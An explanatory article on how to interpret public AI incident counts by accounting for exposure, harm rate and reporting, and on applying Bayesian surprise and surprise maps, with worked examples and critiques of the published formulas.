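# Normalising AI Incident Counts by Exposure with Bayesian Surprise

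## What public AI incident counts and maps show

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an artificial intelligence system caused harm, or nearly did. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather reports of such events from around the world. Journalists, companies and researchers cite their counts to say that AI harms are rising, or that one company has more of them than another. The counts are hard to interpret this way because each one depends on how harmful a system is per use, how much people use it, and how likely a failure is to reach the database. Bayesian surprise is a score for how far data should shift belief among several candidate explanations. Since 2016, researchers have used it to correct much the same problem in maps of crime, unemployment and disease, where raw counts often show little more than where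 people live.

### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by the director of the organisation behind it (McGregor, 2026). By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review each one. In mid-November 2026, its home page showed incident numbers as high as 1,828.

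The two figures differ because one incident may have many reports. A report is a single source document, usually a news article, and an incident is the editors' record of the event behind it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice to the existing incident if it concerns the same event. An incident must be a specific event involving harm or a near miss, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a paper demonstrates a weakness nobody has yet exploited, the database classes it as an issue instead of an incident.

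Incidents vary enormously in size. The 108 records in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database's periodic blog post on new additions, include fake investment advertisements that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors, and a fake Elon Musk who took CA$177,023 from an Ottawa couple. Each counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) describes the same problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. An editor could defensibly record one incident, or one for every family.

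The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates the work, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. A small language model discards the AI-related events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among them overrides the event's label. Software then finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

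The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is a "hazard". A near miss is therefore an incident in the first database and should be a hazard in the second, though the models do not apply this distinction consistently. In November 2026, one of them classed a Romanian bank scam as an incident even though police had stopped it before any money changed hands.

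OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined on 10 November 2026. The latest entries included a forecast of job losses in Germany over fifteen years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, neither of which is a failure of an AI system. Nine days later the total was about 19,243, a gain of about 34 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, or fewer than two a day, according to Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup*. The periods are a few months apart, but the gap of about twentyfold is due far more to how the two projects collect entries than to anything AI systems did in between.

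A language model also assigns the country labels in the OECD monitor. It reads the top three articles on an event, each from a different outlet and ranked by the outlet's standing in its own country, and from these it writes the title, summary, harm type and country. Much AI harm, unlike a bus hitting a wall, has no obvious country. The entries for 19 November 2026 include a forecast of carbon emissions from the world's data centres, labelled United States, and a speech in Geneva by the UN human rights chief, labelled Switzerland. An entry on Russian disinformation across Europe has no country. South Korea received four entries that day for what most readers would call one story, AI-assisted cheating in its college entrance exam. They covered the cases that the authorities detected, a reward scheme for whistleblowers, a lawmaker's call for an investigation and an order to preserve old exam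 papers. The AI Incident Database guide does not list country among the core incident fields, so anyone who wants a national tally must first work out the country of each incident.

### Charts, rankings and maps

A map here means any display that compares counts across places, products or categories. Most of the public displays are charts and ranked lists. The AI Incident Database has pages that count incidents by developer, deployer and harmed party. It also has a "Spatial View", which groups incidents by similarity rather than location. The OECD's labels let users compare entries by country or harm type, and the country labels are enough to colour in a world map. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* is a chart of yearly totals.

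Researchers at MIT run the *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database and charts them by risk domain, cause and severity. Malicious use is the largest domain, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is to make deepfake videos. In an earlier version that compared developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% of the incidents linked to the ten most frequently named developers, and Meta for 10%. Almost half of all incidents had no known developer.

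Company rankings are probably the easiest of these displays to misread. *A third of all AI incidents since 2010 linked to 5 companies*, published by the privacy software seller Surfshark, put Facebook first with 48 incidents, followed by Tesla (40), OpenAI (39), Google (33) and Amazon (24). Tesla and OpenAI have almost the same count, but it is not clear how many conversations with OpenAI's products would be equivalent to a mile driven in a Tesla. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's count can also be high because it has a broad range of products or because past editors applied a tag too freely. They warn researchers against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

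The OECD offers one correction of its own, a chart on the monitor's front page that shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events. According to the accompanying text, this share has fallen even as incidents seem to get more attention. The chart helps counter the impression that bad news about AI is taking over, but it still measures only a share of news. Many more stories about AI investment would lower that share without making any system safer.

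### The deepfake fraud headline

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a January TIME article, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, cautioned in the article that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

A bolder claim followed within weeks, when Atherton published the roundup of 108 new incidents on 2 February with a section headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, adapts disease surveillance methods to AI incidents. It presents the episode as a sign of how much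 the public wants such claims and of the duty to get them right.

The "study" was an editor's commentary on a batch of records. Some of the events were old, including one from 2020, and the section on fraud cites nineteen records as examples. It gives no estimate of how many deepfake frauds occur or how often a deepfake leads to fraud. Atherton may well be right about the trade in scams, but readers of the headline would reasonably assume that somebody had measured it.

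### Exposure, harm rate and reporting

Abraham and colleagues name the same three influences on an uncorrected count: how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how much exposure there is, and how readily people observe and report the harm. In symbols,

μ = E × λ × p

where μ (mu) is the expected count, the number of recorded incidents one would predict for a place, product or period. E is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate λ (lambda) is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability p is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Both λ and p are averages over very mixed events, since a death is much likelier to make the news than a wrong answer about tax.

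Suppose a chatbot's expected incident count doubles from four a quarter to eight. The numbers below are invented, and each of the last three rows changes only one factor.

| Situation | Conversations (E) | Harmful events per million (λ) | Harmful events (E × λ) | Reporting probability (p) | Expected count (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| More use | 20 million | 4 | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
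| More harm per use | 10 million | 8 | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

If use has doubled, twice as many people are harmed, but each conversation is as safe as before. If harm per use has doubled, the product has got worse, and a regulator would want to know why. If reporting has doubled, the same number of people are harmed as before, but newspapers or editors have caught more of the cases. The factors can also cancel out. If use doubles while the harm rate halves, the count stays at four even though each use is safer. McGregor gives self-driving cars as an example of wider deployment combined with less harm per mile.

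The factors we need to know depend on the claim. "Industrial scale" is a claim about the total number of harmful events, E × λ, so we could in principle check the Guardian's headline with the count and a decent estimate of p. A claim that one company's chatbot is more dangerous than another's is about λ, so to check it we need both E and p for each company.

Reporting is the easiest factor to forget, because it can change without anything happening outside the database. Atherton warns that a cluster of incidents from Kosovo came partly from a deliberate search of the local press. Reporting also differs between kinds of event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools, and found actual harm in 38% of them. Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures with no attacker involved, but in only 2 of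 the 199 weaknesses that researchers had responsibly disclosed. The 38% therefore depends mainly on how many disclosures of each kind the registry happened to collect.

### Poisson counts and Bayes' rule

Even when all three factors stay fixed, the count will vary by chance. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a period when they occur independently and at a steady average rate. The probability of seeing exactly n incidents when one expects μ is

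P(n | μ) = μⁿ e^(−μ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The typical spread around the expected count is its square root, so small counts jump about a great deal in proportion to their size. For a chatbot with an expected count of 4, a quarter with 8 or more incidents has a probability of about 5%. In a ranking of a hundred such chatbots, about five would show a doubling through luck alone. With an expected count of 40, the chance of 80 or more is below one in ten million. Real incidents are less well behaved than this, because a single scam network can produce a whole run of them. For deepfakes Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model, a relative of the Poisson that allows for extra spread.

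Bayes' rule tells one how to revise belief in an explanation after seeing the count. For a model M and an observed count n,

P(M | n) = P(n | M) × P(M) / P(n)

Here P(M) is the prior, the belief in the model before seeing the data, and P(M | n) is the posterior, the belief afterwards. P(n | M) is the probability of the count under the model, and P(n) is the average of that probability over all the models, weighted by their priors. The chatbot from the earlier example had 8 incidents in the latest quarter. If we give even odds to "nothing has changed" (μ = 4) and "the expected count has doubled" (μ = 8), the Poisson probability of 8 incidents is 0.030 under the first model and 0.140 under the second. Belief in a doubling therefore rises from 50% to 82%. For a sceptic who started at 10%, it would rise to 34%.

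The doubling could come from more use, more harm per use or more reporting, and each explanation starts with a third of the 50% probability given to the doubling. All three predict 8 incidents, so the data favour none of them over the others, and each ends at about 27%. More quarters of incident counts would not help if the three models kept predicting the same numbers. Telling them apart requires figures from outside the database, either on how much people used the chatbot or on how many of its failures reached the press.

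## How Bayesian surprise is calculated

In the chatbot example, belief in a doubling rose from 50% to 82% after a quarter with 8 incidents. Bayesian surprise measures the size of that shift. Itti and Baldi define it in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* for any observer that revises its beliefs about the world by Bayes' rule, whether a person, a neuron or software.

To calculate it, we first choose a model space, the set of candidate explanations among which we divide belief. We give each model a prior probability, look at the data, and use Bayes' rule to get the posterior. Then we measure how far the posterior lies from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

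S(D) = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

D is the data, and the sum is over every model M. For a continuous range of models, an integral replaces the sum. The logarithm measures the change in belief in one model. In base 2, a doubling counts as 1 and a halving as −1. Itti and Baldi call this unit a "wow", which is the same as a bit. The formula averages these changes, weighting each by the model's probability given the data.

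If models A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the data are three times as probable under A as under B, the posterior probabilities are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

- Model A: 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.75 × 0.585 = 0.439
- Model B: 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.25 × (−1) = −0.250
- Surprise: 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189, or about 0.19 bits

A single term can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only if no belief changes. If two models start at even odds, the total is at most 1 bit, which occurs when the data rule out one of them.

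For the chatbot, moving from 50% to 82% gives a score of 0.33 bits. For the sceptic who started at 10% and ended at 34%, the score is 0.31 bits. Someone who gave the doubling only a 1% chance would end at about 5%, and the score would be 0.05 bits. The score therefore depends on the observer's prior belief as well as the data, as Itti and Baldi intended.

Splitting the doubling into three possible explanations (more use, more harm per use and more reporting) leaves the score at 0.33 bits, because belief in each explanation grows by the same proportion. A high score therefore does not show which explanation is correct.

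*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) measured the divergence in the opposite direction, of the prior from the posterior, so Itti and Baldi's later claim that theirs is the only consistent definition under minimal assumptions seems too strong. In the example with A and B, the reversed divergence is 0.21 bits instead of 0.19. The gap is much larger when the data nearly eliminate a model, because the reversed divergence grows without limit as that model's posterior probability approaches zero. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same direction.

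### The eye-tracking experiment

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprise predicts where people look. Eight volunteers each watched some of 50 video clips while a device tracked their right eye. The clips showed crowded outdoor scenes, television and video games, and lasted just over 25 minutes in total. The analysis used four viewers per clip and 10,192 saccades, which are quick jumps of the eye from one point to another.

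The software applied 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion to small patches of the picture. It kept a set of beliefs about each patch and calculated how far each new frame shifted them. Itti and Baldi compared the resulting map of surprise with five other maps, three based on static properties such as contrast and two on motion or visual outliers. For every saccade, they took each map's value where the eye landed and at randomly chosen points. A good map should have clearly higher values where the eye landed.

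Surprise predicted where viewers looked nearly 20% better than the runner-up, the outlier measure, and 60% better than the best static measure. About 72% of saccades went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% for saccades where all four viewers chose the same target. Baldi and Itti (2010) later scored surprise at 0.7 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Simple contrast scored 0.6, and agreement between one human viewer and another scored 0.8.

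This is good evidence about eye movements, but it does not show that a surprising incident count deserves a regulator's attention. The beliefs in the experiment were about patches of colour and movement, and the software did not represent what the scenes meant. One of the paper's examples, a light that blinks steadily against a still background, is more useful for incident data. An outlier detector keeps responding to the light, but Bayesian surprise fades almost at once because the observer soon expects the blinking.

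### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

The older measure, Shannon surprise, is −log₂ P(D), where P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the models. It measures how improbable an observation was, even if the observation changes no belief. Baldi's example is the "snow" on an untuned television. Any particular frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its Shannon surprise is very high. But after a few seconds the viewer expects snow and learns almost nothing from another frame, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

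Incident data contain plenty of detail that is improbable but uninformative. If a chatbot's incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, the exact minutes at which they occur are extremely improbable, but knowing them adds nothing to what we can learn about the rate from the total count.

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that remains after the update. For the quarter with 8 incidents, Shannon surprise is 3.56 bits, of which 0.33 bits reflect a change of belief. The other 3.23 bits arise because a count of exactly 8 is fairly improbable even under the better of the two models.

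The table below scores several counts against the same pair of models, with expected counts of 4 and 8, at even odds.

| Incidents in the quarter | Belief in a doubling afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Shannon surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 0.005 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 82% | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 99.8% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 30.3 |

A count of 6 is almost equally probable under both models, so it barely changes belief. A count of 4 would score 0.23 bits, since evidence that confirms a model also shifts belief. The last row shows a weakness of Bayesian surprise. Thirty incidents would be extremely improbable under either model, so the Shannon surprise is high. But the Bayesian surprise is hardly different from that for 15, because a count of 15 already makes the doubling almost certain. Bayesian surprise can only compare the models we include, so at least one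 of them needs to allow for very large counts.

Researchers have proposed many other measures. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, examined 18 definitions from neuroscience and related fields and sorted them into four groups:

- Prediction surprise scores how unexpected an observation is, and includes Shannon surprise.
- Change-point surprise scores the evidence that the environment has just changed.
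- Confidence-corrected surprise takes explicit account of how sure the observer was beforehand.
- Information-gain surprise scores how far beliefs move, and includes Bayesian surprise.

They also prove that Bayesian surprise is not a function of Shannon surprise alone, since calculating it requires the observer's full set of beliefs.

Proposals for AI monitoring may use the words "Bayesian" and "surprise" together without using Bayesian surprise. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that watches a single deployed AI and estimates the risks from its data, hardware and models. At each step the system predicts the AI's next input and action, then calculates the Shannon surprise of what actually happened, which is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. The paper also defines a theoretical version with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it compares the true and predicted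 distributions of behaviour, and nobody can calculate it while the system runs because the true distribution is unknown.

CENTRY does use a divergence of posterior from prior elsewhere, as a penalty in the formula for training the model, but Banerjee and Raju do not call it surprise or use it to flag events. They also warn that surprise is not a label for risk, since an unexpected action may be harmless and a harmful one may be entirely predictable. The same warning applies to incident counts, because a product that harms people at a steady, well-known rate will produce very little surprise of either kind.

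### Scoring events as they arrive

So far the model space has held two fixed rates. In practice we rarely know which rates to compare, and it is easier to spread belief over all of them. Itti and Baldi mention this case for a neuron whose candidate models are Poisson processes with different rates. For a chatbot, let r be the number of recorded incidents per 10 million conversations, which combines the harm rate and the reporting probability (λ × p). We describe our belief about r with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

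r^(a−1) e^(−br)

This has a mean of a/b, and we can think of it as the memory of a incidents in b units of exposure. If we now see n incidents in a further E units of exposure, the Poisson probability of that count is proportional to rⁿ e^(−Er). Multiplying the two gives

r^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+E)r)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + E in place of b. Updating is therefore just addition. The surprise in bits is

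S = [ n ψ(a+n) − ln Γ(a+n) + ln Γ(a) + a ln((b+E)/b) − (a+n)E/(b+E) ] / ln 2

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. Standard statistical software has both. To score incidents one by one, set n to 1 and E to the amount of use since the previous incident.

Suppose the chatbot has 10 million conversations every quarter and has averaged 4 incidents a quarter. The next quarter has 8 incidents. The Bayesian surprise depends on how much history we have.

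| History before the new quarter | Estimated rate afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Shannon surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter (a = 4, b = 1) | 6.0 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 4 quarters (a = 16, b = 4) | 4.8 | 0.46 | 4.8 |
| 20 quarters (a = 80, b = 20) | 4.2 | 0.13 | 5.0 |

The Bayesian surprise of the same quarter is about a seventh as large after five years of data as after three months. Its Shannon surprise is slightly higher, because a longer history makes the forecast more precise and a count of 8 a little less probable. Baldi proved for some simple cases that the Bayesian surprise of each new observation falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far.

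The scores also depend on the order of the quarters. Suppose we have one quarter of history with 4 incidents, and the next two quarters are a busy one with 8 and a quiet one with 2, in either order. If the busy quarter comes first, it scores 0.87 bits and the quiet one scores 0.51. If the quiet quarter comes first, it scores 0.27 bits and the busy one scores 1.19, because we had just lowered our estimate. Our final belief about the rate is the same either way, but the scores total 1.38 bits in the first case and 1.46 in the second.

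If we wait and enter both quarters together, as 10 incidents in 20 million conversations, the score is only 0.48 bits. The busy and quiet quarters largely cancel out, and we update the belief once instead of moving it one way and then back. A database that releases its records in large batches will therefore give different scores from one that adds them daily, even if the incidents are identical.

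The direction of the divergence also affects how surprise grows with batch size. Baldi found that in his reversed version, the surprise of a whole batch, measured against a fixed prior, grows in proportion to the number of observations. In the direction Itti and Baldi later used, surprise grows much more slowly for a model with one unknown rate, by about half a bit each time a large dataset doubles. We can fairly compare two products' scores only if both calculations start from comparable beliefs and update on the same schedule.

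### Stubborn models and their remedies

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mutual Information Surprise* that this decline in sensitivity is a flaw. As data accumulate, the observer becomes "stubborn" and may dismiss rare but important events. Their example is the J particle, which lived far longer than physicists expected for its kind. If physicists had merely added its lifetime to what they already knew about particle lifetimes, their beliefs would hardly have changed.

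The criticism is fair, but much of the trouble in this example comes from the narrow model space. A physicist who is only estimating the typical lifetime of particles will learn little from one odd case, but may learn a great deal if they also give even a small probability to an undiscovered kind of particle. Beliefs that barely change are also sometimes appropriate. If the chatbot's true rate has been 4 a quarter for five years, an occasional quarter with 8 is probably chance and ought to score low. They become a problem when the rate can change, as it well might if the developer keeps replacing the product's underlying model.

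The simplest remedy is to multiply a and b by a number below 1 before each update, so that old quarters gradually lose their weight. With a factor of 0.8 and steady use, the retained data settles at the equivalent of four quarters. A quarter with 8 incidents, after a long run averaging 4, would then score 0.46 bits regardless of the product's age. This makes the estimate noisier, because we are discarding information.

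Forgetting old data can make estimates much worse. Wang and colleagues simulated a pollution map in which a new source appeared every 50 time steps, and had software choose where to take measurements. One version discarded all its earlier data whenever the accumulated Shannon surprise passed a threshold. Its average error was between 3 and 37 times that of the same methods without this rule, because the rule kept triggering and left very little data. But the threshold was easy to pass. It corresponded to a combined probability below 0.1 for the observations, and two ordinary quarters of our chatbot, with 4 incidents each, would pass it. The result is therefore evidence against crude resets more than against gradual forgetting.

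Their own proposal, mutual information surprise, tracks changes in mutual information, which measures how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. They estimate mutual information from the first n pairs of inputs and outputs, and again after m more. The surprise is the change between the two estimates. If it falls outside the range they derive for a stable system, something has changed. A rise may mean that the observer has found new structure, and a fall may mean more noise or repetitive sampling.

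In one test, the software received the same input and output a hundred times. Mutual information surprise dropped below its lower limit, correctly showing that learning had stalled. A cumulative version of Bayesian surprise rose throughout, while a version covering only the last 20 steps fell. Both versions tracked changes in predictions rather than in beliefs about parameters, so they were similar but not identical to the measure defined here. In the pollution simulation, a policy based on mutual information surprise cut average errors by between 24% and 76%.

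These results are encouraging for robots and sensors, but it is hard to see how to apply the method to public incident records. The method needs many input-output pairs, including uneventful ones, and an incident database contains failures but not the millions of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

Other remedies adjust how much weight the observer gives to new evidence. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner let surprise itself set the limit on how far beliefs may move, so that a startling observation counts for more against the accumulated past. A change-point model reaches a similar result by adding the possibility of change to the model space. At each step there is some probability c that the old rate has ended and that a new one has replaced it, drawn from the original prior. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the updated belief is then a blend of two others:

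new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief, updated) + γ × (original prior, updated)

The weight γ is the probability, given the new data, that a change has just happened. To find it, divide the probability of the new count under the original prior by its probability under the current belief, and call the ratio B. Then

γ = mB / (1 + mB), where m = c / (1 − c)

Suppose we have the 20 quarters of history from the table, an original prior with a = 4 and b = 1, and a 5% chance of change each quarter. A quarter with 8 incidents raises the probability of a change only from 5% to 6%, but 12 incidents raise it to 30% and 16 raise it to 86%. With 16 incidents, the estimated rate rises from 4 to about 9.3, whereas the ordinary gamma–Poisson model would raise it only to 4.6.

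This seems the best of the remedies for incident counts, because it responds little to ordinary bad luck but still responds to a large jump. It requires a judgement about how often rates change. If the assumed chance of a change were 1% per quarter instead of 5%, the probability of a change after the quarter with 16 incidents would be 55% instead of 86%. The developer's record of model releases would be a sensible starting point for choosing the assumed chance.

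## How a surprise map is built from event counts

The calculations so far have followed a single chatbot through time. A surprise map scores many regions at once and colours each one by how far its count shifts belief among a shared set of models. A region is usually a province or county, but it can be any category with a count, such as a company or a type of harm. *Surprise! Bayesian Weighting for De-Biasing Thematic Maps* (Correll and Heer, 2016) introduced the technique. The project began with counts of dead seabirds, as Michael Correll explained in the Data Stories podcast episode *Surprise Maps with Michael Correll and Jeff Heer*.

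### Three distortions in ordinary maps

A map of raw counts mostly shows where the exposure is, a problem Correll and Heer call base rate bias. They illustrate it with two invented applications that every American had a 10% chance of using, except that one had twice as many users as the other in Washington state. The maps of the two applications look almost identical because the pattern of population hides the one real difference.

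Dividing by population creates a different problem, because rates in small places vary widely by chance. The standard error of an average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the sample size, so it grows as the population shrinks. In a county with one resident, the rate of a disease can only be 0% or 100%. Correll and Heer simulated a disease that gave everyone in the United States the same 0.1% chance of infection. The counties with the highest and lowest rates both clustered in the thinly populated Great Plains.

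The third distortion comes from the colour scale. Most maps scale their colours from the lowest value to the highest, so a new maximum changes the colour of everything else. When Correll and Heer added events at the existing peak of a heatmap, over 90% of the pixels changed colour. Adding outliers in an empty corner changed only 6%, although the outliers were arguably more noteworthy.

### From counts to colours

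To build a surprise map, we first choose the models and give each one a prior probability, usually the same for all. We then turn the events into a density, which for a map of regions is each region's share of the total. Next, we update the models' probabilities with Bayes' rule and calculate the surprise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Finally, we colour each region by its signed surprise. In Correll and Heer's maps, red means more events than expected, blue means fewer, and regions close to expectation are pale.

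Bayes' rule needs the likelihood P(D | M), the probability of the data under each model. Here Correll and Heer take a shortcut. Instead of calculating the probability of the counts, they measure how closely the observed pattern resembles the expected one. For the base-rate model, the formula is

P(D | base rate) = 1 − ½ Σ |O(i) − E(i)|

where O(i) is region i's share of the events and E(i) is its share of the population, or of some other measure of exposure. The result is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all.

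The uniform model expects every region to have the same number of events. With K regions, each one's expected share is 1/K:

P(D | uniform) = 1 − ½ Σ |O(i) − 1/K|

The paper puts the number of events where K should be. This must be a slip, because with that number the expected shares would not add up to 1.

Suppose country A has 80% of a chatbot's users and country B has 20%. Of 10 recorded incidents, 7 are in A and 3 in B. The base-rate model scores 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9, and the uniform model 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. If we start with equal belief in both models, belief in the base-rate model rises to 0.9/1.7, or 53%, and the surprise is 0.0025 bits.

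The third model is the de Moivre funnel. It expects the same underlying rate everywhere, but allows the recorded rates to vary more where exposure is small. For a region with rate r(i) and population n(i), we first calculate how many standard errors the rate lies from the mean rate r̄:

z(i) = (r(i) − r̄) / (σ / √n(i))

The region's likelihood is then

P(i | funnel) = 1 − 2 ∫₀^|z(i)| φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. This is the chance of a z-score at least as far from zero in either direction. A region exactly at the mean scores 1, and one that is two standard errors away scores about 0.05. The average over all the regions is the likelihood for the whole map.

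Other models suit events with exact locations. A Gaussian model predicts that events will cluster around a centre, and a sampled-subset model predicts that later events will resemble earlier ones. Correll and Heer applied these and a uniform model to 313 fires in northern Los Angeles County. After 35 fires, the sampled-subset model, a density built from the first 25, was the most credible of the three, which suggests that fires tend to recur in the same places. The surprise map also showed where later fires had moved further south and west.

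### Crime, unemployment and seabirds

The paper's main example is "mischief" in Canada, a class of property crime that includes vandalism. A map of raw counts highlights the populous southern provinces, while a map of rates per head highlights the sparsely populated territories. On the surprise map, which uses the base-rate and funnel models, Ontario and Quebec stand out for having less mischief than their populations would suggest, and Nunavut's high rate is less prominent. Correll told Data Stories that Alberta and Manitoba stand out as high and have enough people for their rates to deserve attention.

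The same two models reduce the clutter in a map of US unemployment by county in 2008. The ordinary map is a checkerboard, with apparently low unemployment across the Great Plains. The surprise map is almost entirely white, except that the Los Angeles and Detroit areas appear as high and the Washington, D.C. area as low. Los Angeles County's rate was 12.7% against an average of 8.7%, a gap that would be unremarkable in a tiny county but is notable in such a large one.

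The seabird data are probably the closest of these examples to AI incident records. Volunteers walk along beaches and record the dead birds they find, and the map is a table of species by month. Small alcids, the group that includes puffins, made up 43% of the deaths recorded in 2014 and dominate the raw counts. One model gives the usual numbers for each species, and another gives the usual share for each month. The strongest surprise is the near absence of small alcid deaths in January, which normally has about 41% of them but had only 0.15% in 2014.

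Correll said in the interview that more people comb the beaches around Seattle than in the Aleutian Islands. Neither model includes the number of volunteers, so the count could drop because there are fewer dead birds or because fewer volunteers are looking.

### Batch size and the number of events

In a synthetic example, Correll and Heer drew events from a two-dimensional normal distribution and compared a Gaussian model with a uniform one. The maximum surprise was 0.01 bits when they updated after every 5 events and 0.53 bits when they entered 250 events in a single batch. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is the peak of an average over events and the second comes from individual points on a map. But updating on fewer events at a time generally moves belief less.

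Correll and Heer therefore recommend using surprise mainly to rank regions, and advise against seeking a standard scale for all datasets. Their own arithmetic supports this sensible advice. They give the surprise as 0.45 bits when belief moves from 0.5 to 0.75, but that is roughly the first term of the sum. The full sum, as in the earlier example with models A and B, is 0.19 bits.

A more serious problem is that the base-rate formula ignores batch size. It measures the overlap between two sets of percentages, so it gives the same answer for 10 events as for 10,000 if the percentages are the same. The table below applies the formula to the two-country example and compares it with a true Poisson likelihood. We calculate that likelihood by multiplying the Poisson probabilities of the two countries' counts, and both models expect the same total.

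| Incidents in A and B | Belief in base rate (overlap) | Surprise (overlap, bits) | Belief in base rate (Poisson) | Surprise (Poisson, bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 53% | 0.0025 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 70 and 30 | 53% | 0.0025 | 99.6% | 0.96 |
| 7,000 and 3,000 | 53% | 0.0025 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

With the overlap formula, the strength of the evidence depends on how many times we update, not on the number of incidents. If we enter 100 incidents at once, split 70 to 30, belief in the base-rate model ends at 53%. If we enter them as ten batches of 10, each split 7 to 3, it ends at 76%. An analyst could make the belief as strong as they liked by dividing the same data into smaller batches. With the Poisson likelihood, the final belief is 99.6% either way.

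### The funnel formula

The funnel "likelihood" is a two-sided p-value. A likelihood is the probability of the observed count itself, whereas a p-value is the total probability of all results at least as extreme. P-values are useful for finding outliers, but here Bayes' rule weighs the funnel's p-value against the other models' overlap scores, which are on a different scale.

Suppose every region has the same rate and the counts vary only by chance. The p-values then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the funnel's average score is about 0.5. With plenty of events, each region's share is close to its share of the population, so the base-rate model scores nearly 1. Belief in the base-rate model rises from 50% to 67%, which gives 0.08 bits of surprise, even though both models are correct and predict the same rates.

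The standard error also has a problem. Shkolnik (2026), in *bayesiansurpriser*, an R package that implements the method, gives the formula behind the paper's unemployment data. It multiplies the number of standard deviations between a county's rate and the mean by the square root of the county's share of the total population, whereas the formula in the paper uses the square root of the population itself. Using the share, a county with 1% of the population and a rate three standard deviations above the mean would get a z-score of 0.3 and a p-value of 0.76, whether it had 300 people or 3 million.

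Correll and Heer explain Nunavut's high rate as the kind of variation expected in a small population, but Nunavut has roughly 36,000 people. If the national rate were 1 offence per 100 people, we would expect about 360 offences there, with a Poisson standard deviation of 19. Even double the national rate would be 19 standard deviations too high. Offences cluster more than they would under a Poisson distribution, since one vandal may commit several, but only extraordinary clustering would explain a gap that large. Nunavut's high rate is therefore almost certainly real. If the Canadian map used the same formula as the unemployment data, Nunavut faded because it has about 0.1% of Canada's population.

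With a proper standard error, the unemployment map would mark most large counties as surprising, because unemployment differs from place to place. For a county with 100,000 workers and an unemployment rate of 8.7%, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, so a rate of 9.5% would be nine standard errors away. The gentler formula is useful for picking out a few extreme places, but a county it leaves white may still have a rate that chance doesn't explain.

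The small-sample correction works better when the sample is tiny. In 2017 Jens von Bergmann added surprise maps to CensusMapper, a website for exploring Canadian census data. One map of homes that were not anyone's primary residence showed two dark areas in a Vancouver neighbourhood, one with a new development of 570 homes and the other with a single home. The surprise map correctly kept the first and dropped the second. Von Bergmann replaced the average in the funnel formula with the prediction of the user's chosen model, and had to enter the standard deviation by hand.

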